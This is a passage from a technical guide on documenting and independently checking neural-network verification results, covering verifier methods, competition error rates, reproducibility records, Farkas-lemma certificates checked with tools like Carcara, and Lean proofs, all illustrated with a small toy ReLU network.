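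The claim doesn't depend on the language model or the code that handles its output, because the checker rejects any request above the limit. If that code reads 10.00 as 1,000, the checker rejects the request unless the order cost at least 1,000. A reviewer with one day should examine the price lookup, the tool call and the fallback code, because an error there could make the claim false even though the proof is correct.

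A different claim, such as "only customers who are entitled to a refund receive one", depends most on the language model, for which the shop has only a measured accuracy. The record therefore needs a separate map for each claim.

The fallback row is the most worrying. People rarely test fallback code because it rarely runs, as happened with Bhargavan's fallback code. The shop could remove the problem by having the fallback refuse all refunds until the checker works again. If it keeps the present design, the map should at least record how many refunds bypass the checker each month, since the proof covers none of them.

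## Recording the method, the tool and the run

The record should include the method as well as the tool, and describe the run in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Some tools check every case, some calculate safe limits on the output, and some only sample inputs, yet all of them may return UNSAT. A reviewer therefore can't judge how strong the evidence is from a "proved" mark on a coverage map.

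### What each method can prove

Complete verifiers rely on exact search, which splits the problem into cases. In the toy network, 2\*i2 + i3 is never negative, so v2 is always active and only v1 has two cases. If v1 is active, the output is 3\*i2 + i3 - i1, which is at least -1. If v1 is inactive, the output is 2\*i2 + i3, which is at least 0. An output of -2 is therefore impossible.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers use logical reasoning to decide which cases to try and which to rule out, as PICID does. Mixed-integer solvers give each ReLU a variable that is 0 or 1, depending on the case. Both kinds of solver are complete for such queries about ReLU networks.

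Bound propagation automates the hand proof of the toy network's claim by calculating a range for every quantity, layer by layer:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| i1 - i2 | -1 | 1 |
| v1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2\*i2 + i3 | 0 | 3 |
| v2 | 0 | 3 |
| o = v2 - v1 | 0 - 1 = -1 | 3 - 0 = 3 |

The lowest possible output is -1, which proves the claim without any splitting.

Separate ranges are too crude to prove some other claims, such as the claim that o + i1 is never negative. This is true because v1 never exceeds i1, but adding the two ranges gives a lower limit of -1, so the tool returns "unknown". Tools such as α,β-CROWN get tighter limits by passing on linear formulas instead of single numbers. For example, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2 for x between -1 and 1. Using this limit for v1 shows that o + i1 is at least -0.5, which is still not enough to prove the claim. Branch-and-bound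 then splits v1 into its two cases. The sum is 3\*i2 + i3 in one and i1 + 2\*i2 + i3 in the other, and neither can be negative, so the claim holds.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every possible output and checks whether it overlaps the forbidden region. If there is no overlap, the property holds. An overlap is a real violation if the tool computed the set exactly, because an exact set contains only outputs the network can produce. If the tool computed a looser set, the overlap may be a false alarm.

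Statistical methods give a weaker guarantee. If someone runs the toy network on 4,603 random inputs and finds no violation, they can state with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of inputs drawn the same way violate the property. A controller that runs ten times a second could still violate it every couple of minutes. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the inputs in use follow a different pattern, for instance because an attacker chooses them. A record of such a result has to include the confidence level, the failure rate and how the inputs were drawn.

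Readers often can't tell from a tool's name which kind of guarantee a result has. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, usually does reachability analysis, but for large networks it also has a statistical method, which its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox searches for the most extreme outputs it can find and returns UNSAT if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet the 2026 competition gave SobolBox full points for 204 of them, as Ladner and colleagues report. Readers could mistake a record that said only "UNSAT, SobolBox" for a proof.

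The guarantee can depend on the hardware. PyRAT's developers said in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that their tool's bounds account for rounding errors, and that year they ran it on a machine without a GPU. Their 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs, and they chose a machine with a GPU. Anyone reading "proved with PyRAT" therefore needs to know whether the calculation ran on a CPU or a GPU.

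### How often verifiers are wrong

VNN-COMP is the best public source on verifier errors. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". If tools disagree, the one that reported a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

Even with this penalty, a team that cared only about points should answer whenever it is more than about 94% sure (150/160), which is far short of proof. The organisers also can't penalise a false UNSAT unless they know the right answer or some tool finds a counterexample.

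Eight of the thirteen tools had errors in the main track in 2026:

| Tool | Place | Correct answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Benchmark with the most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench (planted counterexamples) |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP (sentences), 86 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU, 14 |
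| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 | Distribution shift, 7 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP, 54 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 | Image generation, 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 | safeNLP, 661 |

These counts combine false UNSAT results with violations that a tool found but failed to document. Agate is an early-stage tool, and a last-minute bug made its counterexample files invalid. On ACAS Xu it lost points on 46 of the 47 properties that have counterexamples and got credit for none, so most of its 955 errors are probably of the second kind. Those are a nuisance, but a false UNSAT could lead someone to rely on an unsafe network, so a record that cites a tool's error count should separate the two.

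A high place in the competition isn't evidence of reliability either. NeuralSAT came fourth despite 94 errors, because a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero. It made 86 of those errors on safeNLP, where it could lose no more than the 100 points available.

Vibecheck, the tool written with a coding agent, had no errors, and neither did PyRAT, NNV, Bright or n2v. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that all their proofs are valid, because on most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers to the hardest questions.

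### Benchmarks with known answers

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using test cases whose correct answers are known in advance, so anyone can check a tool's results against them. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino generated 50 logic puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't, and turned each into a network.

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead planted counterexamples in networks. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on chosen inputs but right answers on any nearby input that an automated attack could find. They then ran a much stronger attack, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and discarded every planted counterexample it found. The 206 that remained are hard to find because they are very close to inputs the network classifies correctly. Any verifier that returns UNSAT for a property with one of these counterexamples has a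 bug.

The benchmark exposed false proofs by three well-known tools. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" all nine false properties. The network used average pooling, which replaces each patch of an image with its average. Both tools relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which computed bounds as if the distance between patches always equaled their width. When it didn't, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. The developers have since fixed this error. The 2023 version of Marabou, the verifier that PICID builds on, "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it worked with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

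The pooling bug shows that agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they share the relevant code. SuperSimple, for example, uses auto_LiRPA, as α,β-CROWN does, so it would be a poor choice for checking α,β-CROWN's bounds. The record should list a verifier's main libraries so that a reviewer can choose a more independent tool.

Marabou also reported proving every property in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark in 2023, but that result later turned out to be unsound. This is a good reason to be cautious about ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026.

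A version of SoundnessBench is now part of the competition. The winner's only error was on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed. But the 2026 version contains only a few common operators and no average pooling, so it wouldn't catch the auto_LiRPA bug. A reviewer should check that a verifier's tests cover the operators in the network being verified.

A developer can also test a verifier by running the network on many inputs and checking that every intermediate value lies within the verifier's bounds. If a verifier put v1 between 0 and 0.5, the input (1, 0, 0) would expose the mistake, because it makes v1 equal to 1. ACT includes such a check. The check can expose a wrong bound only if one of the tested inputs produces a value outside it, so passing is weak evidence that the bounds are right, and a certificate provides stronger evidence.

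### What a reviewer needs to repeat a run

To repeat a run, a reviewer needs the network and query files and the following details:

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tool and exact commit (the identifier of one version of its code) | α,β-CROWN has one code repository for the competition and another for general use |
| Library versions | The pooling bug was in a library, not in the verifiers' own code |
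| Settings | On the pooling network, α,β-CROWN gave nine false proofs when it split on neurons and six when it split on inputs |
| Number format and hardware | α,β-CROWN can calculate in 32 or 64 bits, and its memory use limits which machines can run it |
| Solver licences | Several tools need Gurobi or MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source, with a free licence for academic research |
| Random seeds | A search for counterexamples may succeed from one starting point and fail from another |
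| Time limit | NeuralSAT needed 43 seconds for one ACAS Xu property, so a 30-second limit would have made it "unknown" |
| Complete logs | They can show which method gave the answer, and any warnings |
| Container image, with its hash | It preserves the software even if a library later disappears from the internet |

It is best to have a script fill in these entries. The 2025 and 2026 competition reports list the same commit for NeuralSAT, and a reader can't tell from them whether the team entered the same code twice or someone copied the old entry. A script that writes the commit to the log at the start of each run would show which code ran.

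The competition is a good model for the rest. Each team has to supply one script that installs its tool, including any licences, without human help, and another that runs the tool with a given network, query and time limit. The organisers then run every tool themselves and publish the results with the scoring scripts. In 2026 they also published the evaluation platform, which runs the same process on anyone's server in a Docker container (a package that holds a program together with the software it needs). If a developer prepares a verification record this way, an auditor can run one command instead of working through installation problems. The auditor still needs suitable hardware, because a container doesn't include a GPU.

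Verification conferences such as CAV (Computer-Aided Verification) offer another model, artifact evaluation. Authors submit their software and data with instructions, and volunteer reviewers try to reproduce the paper's main results. Many authors also put the files in a permanent archive, as Isac and colleagues did with PICID's code. Outside reviewers often find a missing file or an unclear instruction that the authors would miss on their own machines.

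Repeating a result doesn't show that it is correct, though. Anyone who reran α,β-CROWN on the pooling network before the fix would have got the same false proofs.

### Timeouts and unknown answers

A record that lists only successes can be badly misleading. Ladner and colleagues report how α,β-CROWN did on two image classifiers, one of them a wider version of the other. For each of 10,000 images, the property was that the network gives the right answer and keeps giving it when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The tool had 1,000 seconds per image:

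| Result | Standard network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 6,604 | 6,028 |
| Timed out | 658 | 1,433 |
| The rest (wrong answer or counterexample) | 2,738 | 2,539 |

A developer who left out the timeouts could report that 70.7% of the settled properties hold for the standard network and 70.4% for the wide one, which makes the two look about equally robust. But each timed-out property could be true or false, so the share of all properties that hold is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. These results don't establish which network is more robust.

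The record should give the number of properties attempted, the number with each outcome, and the reason for every unsettled result. More time might settle a property that timed out, but it won't help if an incomplete method has finished and returned "unknown", or if the tool doesn't support one of the network's operators.

The wording of results also matters. On the competition's traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 properties and left the other nine unsettled. "No violation found in nine cases" would be true, but it could mislead readers into thinking those properties were verified, when no tool proved any of them.

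If a developer tried several tools, the record should include the results from all of them. For example, ACT returned UNSAT for 77 vision-transformer properties that the winning tool could not settle. A reviewer who saw only ACT's results wouldn't know to check those 77 first.

### What has to be redone after a change

A verification record describes one model at one time. Some entries lapse when something changes, while others stay valid:

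| Change | What lapses | What usually stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Proofs about the network, their certificates and the file hashes | The formal property and its review, if the inputs and outputs keep their meaning |
| New runtime library or processor | Evidence about rounding and error margins | Proofs about the network in real arithmetic |
| Bug found in the verifier | UNSAT results from the affected versions | Counterexamples, which anyone can rerun |
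| Wider input range | Proofs for the old range | Counterexamples |
| Narrower input range | Counterexamples outside the new range | Proofs |

Software can detect many of these changes. For example, a build script can compare the hash of the model about to ship with the recorded hash, and stop the release if they differ. A bug in a verifier is harder to detect, because someone has to hear about it. When the auto_LiRPA developers fixed the pooling bug, anyone whose records listed library versions could look up which results to rerun.

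*Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on designing hardware and software for AI, gives three conditions for safely keeping old proofs after a change. Each proof must have a complete list of what it depends on, no proof may depend on itself through other proofs, and everything the change affects must be checked again. Completeness is probably the hardest condition to meet. A developer who forgot to list a library wouldn't know that updating it affects the proof.

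Retraining usually changes every weight, so the old proof rarely carries over directly. Researchers have tried to reuse the search instead. The method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the case splits that worked for the old network, provided the new one has the same architecture. For the toy network, it could start with the two cases for v1 and calculate new bounds in each. The result is a new proof about the new weights that reuses only the choice of splits. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does something similar for exact search, searching first in the case that contained the old network's counterexample, if there was one. How much time this saves depends on how much the network has changed.

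Reuse is simpler when the network stays the same and only the query changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives conditions under which a verifier can keep the combinations of cases it has already ruled out.

Another approach is to store a proof about the later layers as a template. In the toy network, if v1 is at most 1.5 and v2 is at least 0, the output is at least -1.5. If someone later raises the upper limit on i1 to 1.3, v1 is at most 1.3, so the template settles the new query without a new analysis of the last layer. The template would also apply after retraining that changed only the first layer, as long as the new limits on v1 and v2 fell within the template's.

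Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) tested templates on up to 750,000 related queries per network in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. An existing method made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks but up to 14% slower on others, where few queries fitted a template and the tool wasted time checking for matches. Their own method first tries 200 sample queries per image and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method.

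For small networks, such savings are hardly worth the extra complexity. α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds on most of the ACAS Xu properties, so a developer can rerun all 186 after every change. Reuse makes more sense for networks that take days to verify. The record should then state which results come from an earlier run, which model file that run checked, and why the results still apply.

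## Certificates that let others check a neural-network result

A reviewer who wants to check an UNSAT answer without trusting the verifier needs a certificate, because rerunning a faulty verifier repeats its errors.

A counterexample needs no separate certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, explain why an UNSAT answer, which means that no counterexample exists, is harder to certify. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. If every UNSAT answer had a certificate that stayed reasonably short as networks grew, NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open problem in computer science. Some true properties therefore probably have only very long certificates.

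### Farkas' lemma

The certificates that Marabou and PICID write are based on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear equations has no solution within given limits on the variables, the lemma guarantees that multiplying the equations by suitable numbers and adding them up gives a single equation that is clearly impossible. Its left side has to equal 0, but the limits make it negative.

In symbols, let x be the list of variables and A the table of coefficients, with one row per equation. The equations are A·x = 0, and the limits are l ≤ x ≤ u. Let w be a list of multipliers, one per equation, and write the weighted sum of the equations as

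```
w·A·x = c1*x1 + c2*x2 + ... + cn*xn
```

The equations have no solution within the limits if and only if some w satisfies

```
(sum of cj*uj over all cj > 0) + (sum of cj*lj over all cj < 0) < 0
```

The left side of this inequality is the largest value the weighted sum could take. A variable with a positive coefficient contributes most at its upper limit, and one with a negative coefficient at its lower limit.

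Finding w may take a long search, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. The checker relies on only half of the lemma, that there is no solution if such a w exists. The verifier's developers rely on the other half, that w exists whenever there is no solution, to know that there is always a w to record in that case.

### The toy network's certificate

To apply the lemma, Isac and colleagues turn the toy network into five equations. Here b1 and b2 are the numbers that go into the two ReLUs, and f1 and f2 are the numbers that come out, which are the values of v1 and v2:

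```
e1:  i1 - i2 - b1   = 0
e2:  2*i2 + i3 - b2 = 0
e3:  f2 - f1 - o    = 0
e4:  f1 - b1 - a1   = 0
e5:  f2 - b2 - a2   = 0
```

The last two equations define a1 and a2 as the amount each ReLU adds to its input. If b1 is -0.3, the ReLU outputs 0, so a1 is 0.3. If b1 is 0.3, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so a1 is 0. Neither a1 nor a2 is ever negative.

The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and f1, f2, a1 and a2 are at least 0. To look for a violation, the verifier adds the constraint that o is at most -2.

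These equations and limits don't yet lead to a contradiction, because they don't require f1 to be the ReLU of b1. For example, i1 = 1, b1 = 1, f1 = 2, a1 = 1 and o = -2, with everything else at 0, satisfies all of them. The certificate therefore splits v1 into its two cases.

If v1 is active, a1 is 0. The certificate gives the multipliers 1, -1, -1, -1 and 1:

| Equation | Multiplier | Left side after multiplying |
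|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1 | i1 - i2 - b1 |
| e2 | -1 | -2\*i2 - i3 + b2 |
| e3 | -1 | -f2 + f1 + o |
| e4 | -1 | -f1 + b1 + a1 |
| e5 | 1 | f2 - b2 - a2 |
| Sum | | i1 - 3\*i2 - i3 + a1 - a2 + o |

Every row equals 0, so their sum must equal 0. But i1 is at most 1, a1 is 0, o is at most -2, and the other three terms cannot raise the total. The sum is therefore at most 1 + 0 - 2 = -1, which is a contradiction.

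If v1 is inactive, f1 is 0. The certificate multiplies e3 by -1 and ignores the other equations, which gives -f2 + f1 + o. This sum has to equal 0, but it is at most 0 + 0 - 2 = -2. Both cases are impossible, so o is always greater than -2.

A property can have many valid certificates. In the active case, the multipliers 1, 0, -1, -1 and 0 also work. They give i1 - i2 - f2 + a1 + o, which is again at most -1. This certificate uses no limits on i3, and the claim doesn't need them.

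No certificate exists for a false claim. If retraining doubled the weight on v1, e3 would become f2 - 2\*f1 - o = 0. The multipliers 2, 0, -1, -2 and 0 would then give 2\*i1 - 2\*i2 - f2 + 2\*a1 + o in the active case, which is at most 2 - 2 = 0. Since 0 isn't negative, a checker would reject these multipliers. It would reject any others too, because (1, 0, 0) would be a counterexample.

### Proof trees and bound lemmas

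A larger network needs many splits, so Marabou writes its certificate as a proof tree. Each branching point splits on one ReLU, and each leaf, the end of a branch, holds the multipliers for one combination of cases. The toy network's tree has one split and two leaves.

The checker first compares the equations and limits at the root with the original query. It then confirms that each split in the tree covers both cases of a ReLU in the network and that the multipliers at each leaf give a negative number.

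Checking the splits is as important as checking the arithmetic. For example, the claim that the toy network's output is always greater than -0.5 is false, but it holds in the inactive case, and multiplying e3 by -1 proves it there. The active case contains the counterexample (1, 0, 0). If a faulty verifier omitted that case, every leaf in its tree would still pass the arithmetic check, so the checker must also detect that a branch is missing.

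Verifiers avoid many splits by working out tighter limits as they run. When a new limit follows from the equations alone, Marabou includes the reasoning in the multipliers. When it depends on how a ReLU behaves, Marabou records a bound lemma, which consists of multipliers for the old limit and the name of the rule that gives the new one. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists the eight rules that Marabou uses for ReLUs.

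Under one of these rules, if the input of a ReLU is at most some non-negative number, so is its output. With this rule, the toy network doesn't need a split. By equation e1, b1 is at most 1, so by the rule f1 is also at most 1. Multiplying e3 by -1 then gives a sum of at most 0 + 1 - 2 = -1. A program can check this version of the three-sentence proof that a person would write.

In their 2022 tests, Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries and got 113 UNSAT answers. The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per answer. In 16 of the certificates, a total of 77 leaves had wrong multipliers, probably because of rounding. The researchers checked each of these leaves with cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver, which showed in under 20 seconds per leaf that there was no violation, so the UNSAT answers were correct despite the errors in the certificates.

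Writing certificates made Marabou only 5.7% slower on average. But the researchers had switched off some parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the full slowdown was probably greater.

### PICID, Alethe and Carcara

PICID builds on Marabou but writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard format for proofs from SMT solvers. An Alethe proof is a list of commands. Some introduce assumptions, which for the toy network are the five equations, the limits and the definitions of the two ReLUs. Each of the others derives a new statement by a named rule, and the last derives a contradiction.

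Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic requires a multiplier for every limit as well as every equation. In the active case, the toy network's certificate uses 3 for "i2 is at least 0" and 1 for each of the other five limits. When the checker adds everything up, the variables cancel and only -1 is left. PICID calculates the multipliers for the limits in exact arithmetic.

A separate program, Carcara, checks the commands one by one, also in exact arithmetic. Nobody has proved Carcara correct, but it is much smaller than PICID, and people already use it to check proofs from other solvers. A reviewer who wants more assurance can translate an Alethe proof into the proof assistant Isabelle and check it there.

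PICID also uses the certificates to speed up its search. Suppose it has assumed a case for each of ten neurons and reaches a contradiction. If the multipliers show that the contradiction depends on only two of the assumptions, PICID can rule out every combination that contains those two, including many it hasn't tried. PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that also wrote Alethe proofs, measured on UNSAT queries that both tools solved.

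Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP. These are the results when it ran on 16 processor cores:

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Certificate passed | Certificate had gaps | Certificate failed | Check not finished | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
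| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The reported figure of over 99% valid certificates covers only those that Carcara finished checking, of which 527 out of 532 passed. PICID gave 598 UNSAT answers in total, so only 88% of them have a certificate that passed Carcara's check. A record should give both percentages.

Cersyve has the weakest results, with only six of ten certificates passing. Its networks help show that a control system is safe, which is the kind of use where a certificate would matter most. The benchmark is small, but its failures are easy to miss in the overall pass rate of 99%.

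A gap, or "hole" in Alethe, is a step that the certificate leaves unproved. PICID tests each set of multipliers before writing it down, and marks the step as a hole if the test fails. Carcara then checks the remaining steps and reports the certificate as "holey".

On one Cersyve query, PICID returned UNSAT, meaning that no counterexample exists, although Marabou had found one. PICID's certificate had holes at the cases PICID may have solved incorrectly, so the developers knew where to look for the error. A reviewer who accepted the certificate despite its holes would have accepted a false claim.

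### Short certificates that are slow to check

NeuralSAT takes a different approach, which Duong and Nguyen present in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). According to Isac and colleagues, its certificates are compact and leave out many details. The checker has to fill these in by repeatedly running a mixed-integer solver, so it does much more work than Carcara.

On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT settled all 180 queries, 135 of them as UNSAT, while PICID settled 110 of those 135 even with 16 cores. But 55 of NeuralSAT's 135 UNSAT answers had no certificate. Its checker confirmed 58 of the 80 certificates it did have and ran out of time or memory on the other 22. On the queries that every tool solved, checking took an average of 731 seconds for NeuralSAT and 288 seconds for PICID.

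PICID's developers ran this comparison, and technical problems limited it to one benchmark, so NeuralSAT might do better if its own developers ran it. More fundamentally, the solver inside NeuralSAT's checker uses rounded arithmetic, so both the verifier and its checker could make rounding errors.

### A checker with proofs of its own

The original Marabou checker also rounds, which is risky when the sum at a leaf is close to 0. In the toy network with the doubled weight, the largest possible sum is exactly 0. With weights that require rounding, an error could turn that 0 into a tiny negative number, and the checker would accept a certificate for a false claim.

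The multipliers can be approximate, because only the checker's arithmetic has to be exact. If PICID had rounded the fourth multiplier in the toy certificate to -0.999, the b1 and f1 terms would no longer cancel completely, but the sum would still be at most -0.999. Any multipliers that give a negative sum are a valid proof, however the verifier found them.

Desmartin and colleagues used Imandra, a theorem prover that calculates with exact numbers, to write a new checker for Marabou's certificates. Imandra's users can write a program and prove facts about it in the same language, so they don't need a separate model of the program, which might differ from the code. The researchers proved that valid multipliers rule out a solution, that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility, and that all eight ReLU rules are correct.

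The 2024 version doesn't prove that a property holds whenever the whole checker accepts its certificate, and leaves that theorem to future work. The PICID paper calls this the only formally verified checker for such certificates that its authors know of. It adds that the checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, so it works only for small networks. A record that cites a "verified checker" should give the version and the exact theorem.

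The Imandra checker provides extra assurance but is much slower than Marabou's own checker. On 90 UNSAT answers about a network that steers a small robot, Marabou's checker took about 0.05 seconds per certificate and the Imandra checker took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. If the ratio held for larger networks, a certificate that Marabou's checker handles in a minute would take the Imandra checker about a day and a half. Desmartin and colleagues believe much of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible.

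For now, it makes sense to check every certificate with a fast checker that uses exact arithmetic, and to use the slowest checker only for a few important properties.

### Making certificates smaller

Certificates can be too big to store or check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that Marabou's certificates for ACAS Xu contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers on average. Each list has one number per equation, and a network with 300 ReLUs needs about 600 equations. An average certificate therefore has room for around 180 million numbers, though many of them are 0.

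Many of the lists belong to lemmas that the final proof never uses. The toy network's published certificate includes a lemma that v2 is always active, so that a2 is at most 0. The active case for v1 uses only the lower limit on a2, and the inactive case doesn't involve a2 at all, so PICID would delete this lemma.

A lemma used in the proof can be unnecessary if the contradiction still holds without it. Suppose the toy query already gave f1 an upper limit of 1.5, and a lemma lowered it to 1. The sum -f2 + f1 + o is at most -1 with the lemma and at most -0.5 without it. Both limits are negative, so the certificate doesn't need the lemma. Isac and colleagues start with the lemmas that make the least difference and remove as many as they can while keeping the sum negative.

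They tested both steps on ACAS Xu with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Method | Average lists per certificate | Average checking time | UNSAT answers | Queries that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every lemma | 302,021 | 66 seconds | 82 | 57 |
| Remove unused lemmas | 59,231 | 8.7 seconds | 107 | 0 |
| Also remove unnecessary ones | 52,890 | 7.8 seconds | 104 | 11 |

The first step accounts for most of the saving. The second step makes the certificates a little smaller, but Marabou solved slightly fewer queries with it. Across six benchmarks, the best method cut the number of lists by 37% to 82% and slowed Marabou by up to about 20%. That slowdown is reasonable, since a verifier that runs out of memory produces neither an answer nor a certificate.

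### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that certain equations and limits have no solution, but not that they describe the right network. PICID's preprocessing creates these equations and limits, so a mistake there could lead to a valid certificate for the wrong problem.

For the toy network, a reviewer can compare the five equations with the network's definition in a minute. For a large network, someone would have to write a second program to produce the equations independently. Even then, the two sets might not match line by line, because PICID simplifies its equations during preprocessing. Preprocessing sometimes solves a query completely, which is why 54 of the 598 UNSAT answers in PICID's tests had no certificate, although these were probably among the easiest queries.

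Certificates are also available only for some kinds of network. PICID supports only ReLUs, while Marabou's certificates can cover other functions made of straight pieces, such as max pooling, which takes the largest of several numbers. Transformers use smooth functions such as Softmax, so neither tool can yet produce certificates for the vision transformers in VNN-COMP.

Speed is another limit. PICID took about ten minutes on average, using 16 cores, to reach an UNSAT answer on ACAS Xu properties, whereas α,β-CROWN settles most of them in seconds. Much of the difference comes from bound propagation with linear formulas, which the fastest verifiers use and PICID doesn't. Isac and colleagues describe such methods as inherently hard to write proofs for, and plan to work on them next.

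Finally, the equations describe the network in exact arithmetic, so the developer still has to deal separately with rounding on the deployed machine.

### Exact fractions, simpler networks and verified verifiers

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes that verifiers write all their multipliers as exact fractions. The method writes each limit as one inequality in a system A·v ≤ b, and each equation as two. The checker then only needs to test that no multiplier y is negative, that all the variables cancel (y·A = 0), and that the number left on the right is negative (y·b < 0). A similar test checks that new limits follow from old ones, and a reviewer could write a program for all of these tests in an afternoon.

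Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction involving d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The toy network's equations have ten variables, so 11 multipliers are always enough. The published certificate uses 11 in the active case, counting those for the limits, and the shorter version without i3 uses eight. This maximum applies to each leaf, though, and a certificate may need an enormous number of leaves.

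PICID's Alethe certificates already contain exact multipliers, and Carcara checks them exactly. Gokavarapu's format appeals mainly because it is simple. But Alethe has existing checkers, and its proofs can be brought into Isabelle, so it is probably the better choice for a developer who wants outsiders to check the result today.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, suggest proving the property for a smaller network rather than the original. The smaller network gives a range of outputs for each input. The certificate contains a proof of the property for the smaller network and a proof that its range always includes the original network's output.

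In the toy network, v2 always lies between 0 and 3, so a developer could replace it with that whole range. The smaller network then outputs -v1 plus any number from 0 to 3. Since v1 is at most 1, this output is never below -1, which proves the claim. The second part of the certificate only has to show that v2 stays between 0 and 3 and that the rest of the network is unchanged.

Verifying a smaller network in place of the original could shorten certificates a lot when many neurons behave alike. But if the smaller network is too crude, it may violate a property that the original satisfies, and the verifier has to add detail to it and try again. Elboher and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress and had not implemented or tested the method when they wrote it, so nobody knows how much it would shorten certificates in practice.

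Another option is to prove the verifier correct, after which its answers wouldn't need certificates. Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier such as Marabou because of its size and complexity. Some researchers have instead written small verifiers designed from the start to be proved correct. One, the Rocq-NN-Roll prover, handles only networks with a few neurons, according to Isac and colleagues. Certificates look more practical because developers can keep changing the verifier without anyone having to redo a proof of its correctness.

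### What to record about a certificate

A developer who supplies certificates should include enough information for a reviewer to check them and to see which results lack one:

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Certificate file and its hash | The reviewer can confirm that it is the file the developer checked |
| File with the equations and limits | The certificate is only about this problem, and the reviewer has to compare it with the network and the query |
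| Checker, with its version and type of arithmetic | A checker that rounds can accept a false proof |
| Outcome for every UNSAT answer | Passed, had gaps, failed, not finished and no certificate mean very different things |
| Steps outside the certificate | For PICID, this includes all preprocessing |
| Time and memory for checking | PICID's developers allowed 64 gigabytes, more than many laptops have |

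The file with the equations reveals the network's weights, so a developer who wants to keep the model secret needs another way to convince outsiders.

Making proofs mandatory for UNSAT answers is a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Requiring them now would exclude many of the strongest results, because few verifiers can write certificates and those that can are slower. But developers can combine tools. Elboher and colleagues suggest running any fast verifier first and attempting a certificate only after it returns UNSAT. A developer could do this for the properties that matter most for safety, and mark the remaining UNSAT answers as "proved, no certificate".

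## Checking proofs written in a proof assistant

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can express properties that no neural-network verifier supports, including properties of ordinary software. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and the assistant's kernel accepts or rejects it, as a proof checker does for a neural-network certificate. A reviewer also has to make sure that the kernel checked the right theorem and that nothing interfered with the check.

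### From source text to the kernel

In Lean, the toy network's claim and its proof could look like this, with each ReLU written as the larger of a number and 0:

```
import Mathlib

theorem toy_safe (i1 i2 i3 : ℝ)
    (h1 : 0 ≤ i1 ∧ i1 ≤ 1) (h2 : 0 ≤ i2 ∧ i2 ≤ 1)
    (h3 : 0 ≤ i3 ∧ i3 ≤ 1) :
    max (2*i2 + i3) 0 - max (i1 - i2) 0 > -2 := by
  have a : max (i1 - i2) 0 ≤ 1 :=
    max_le (by linarith [h1.2, h2.1]) (by norm_num)
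  have b : 0 ≤ max (2*i2 + i3) 0 := le_max_right _ _
  linarith
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The theorem's statement ends at `:= by`, and the proof follows.

Lean first elaborates the text, filling in what the author left out, such as the fact that -2 is a real number here. It also runs the tactics, which are commands that search for parts of the proof. For example, `linarith` searches for multipliers that turn the known inequalities into a contradiction, much like those in a Farkas certificate. Elaboration produces a proof term, which spells out every logical step, and the kernel checks that this term proves the statement.

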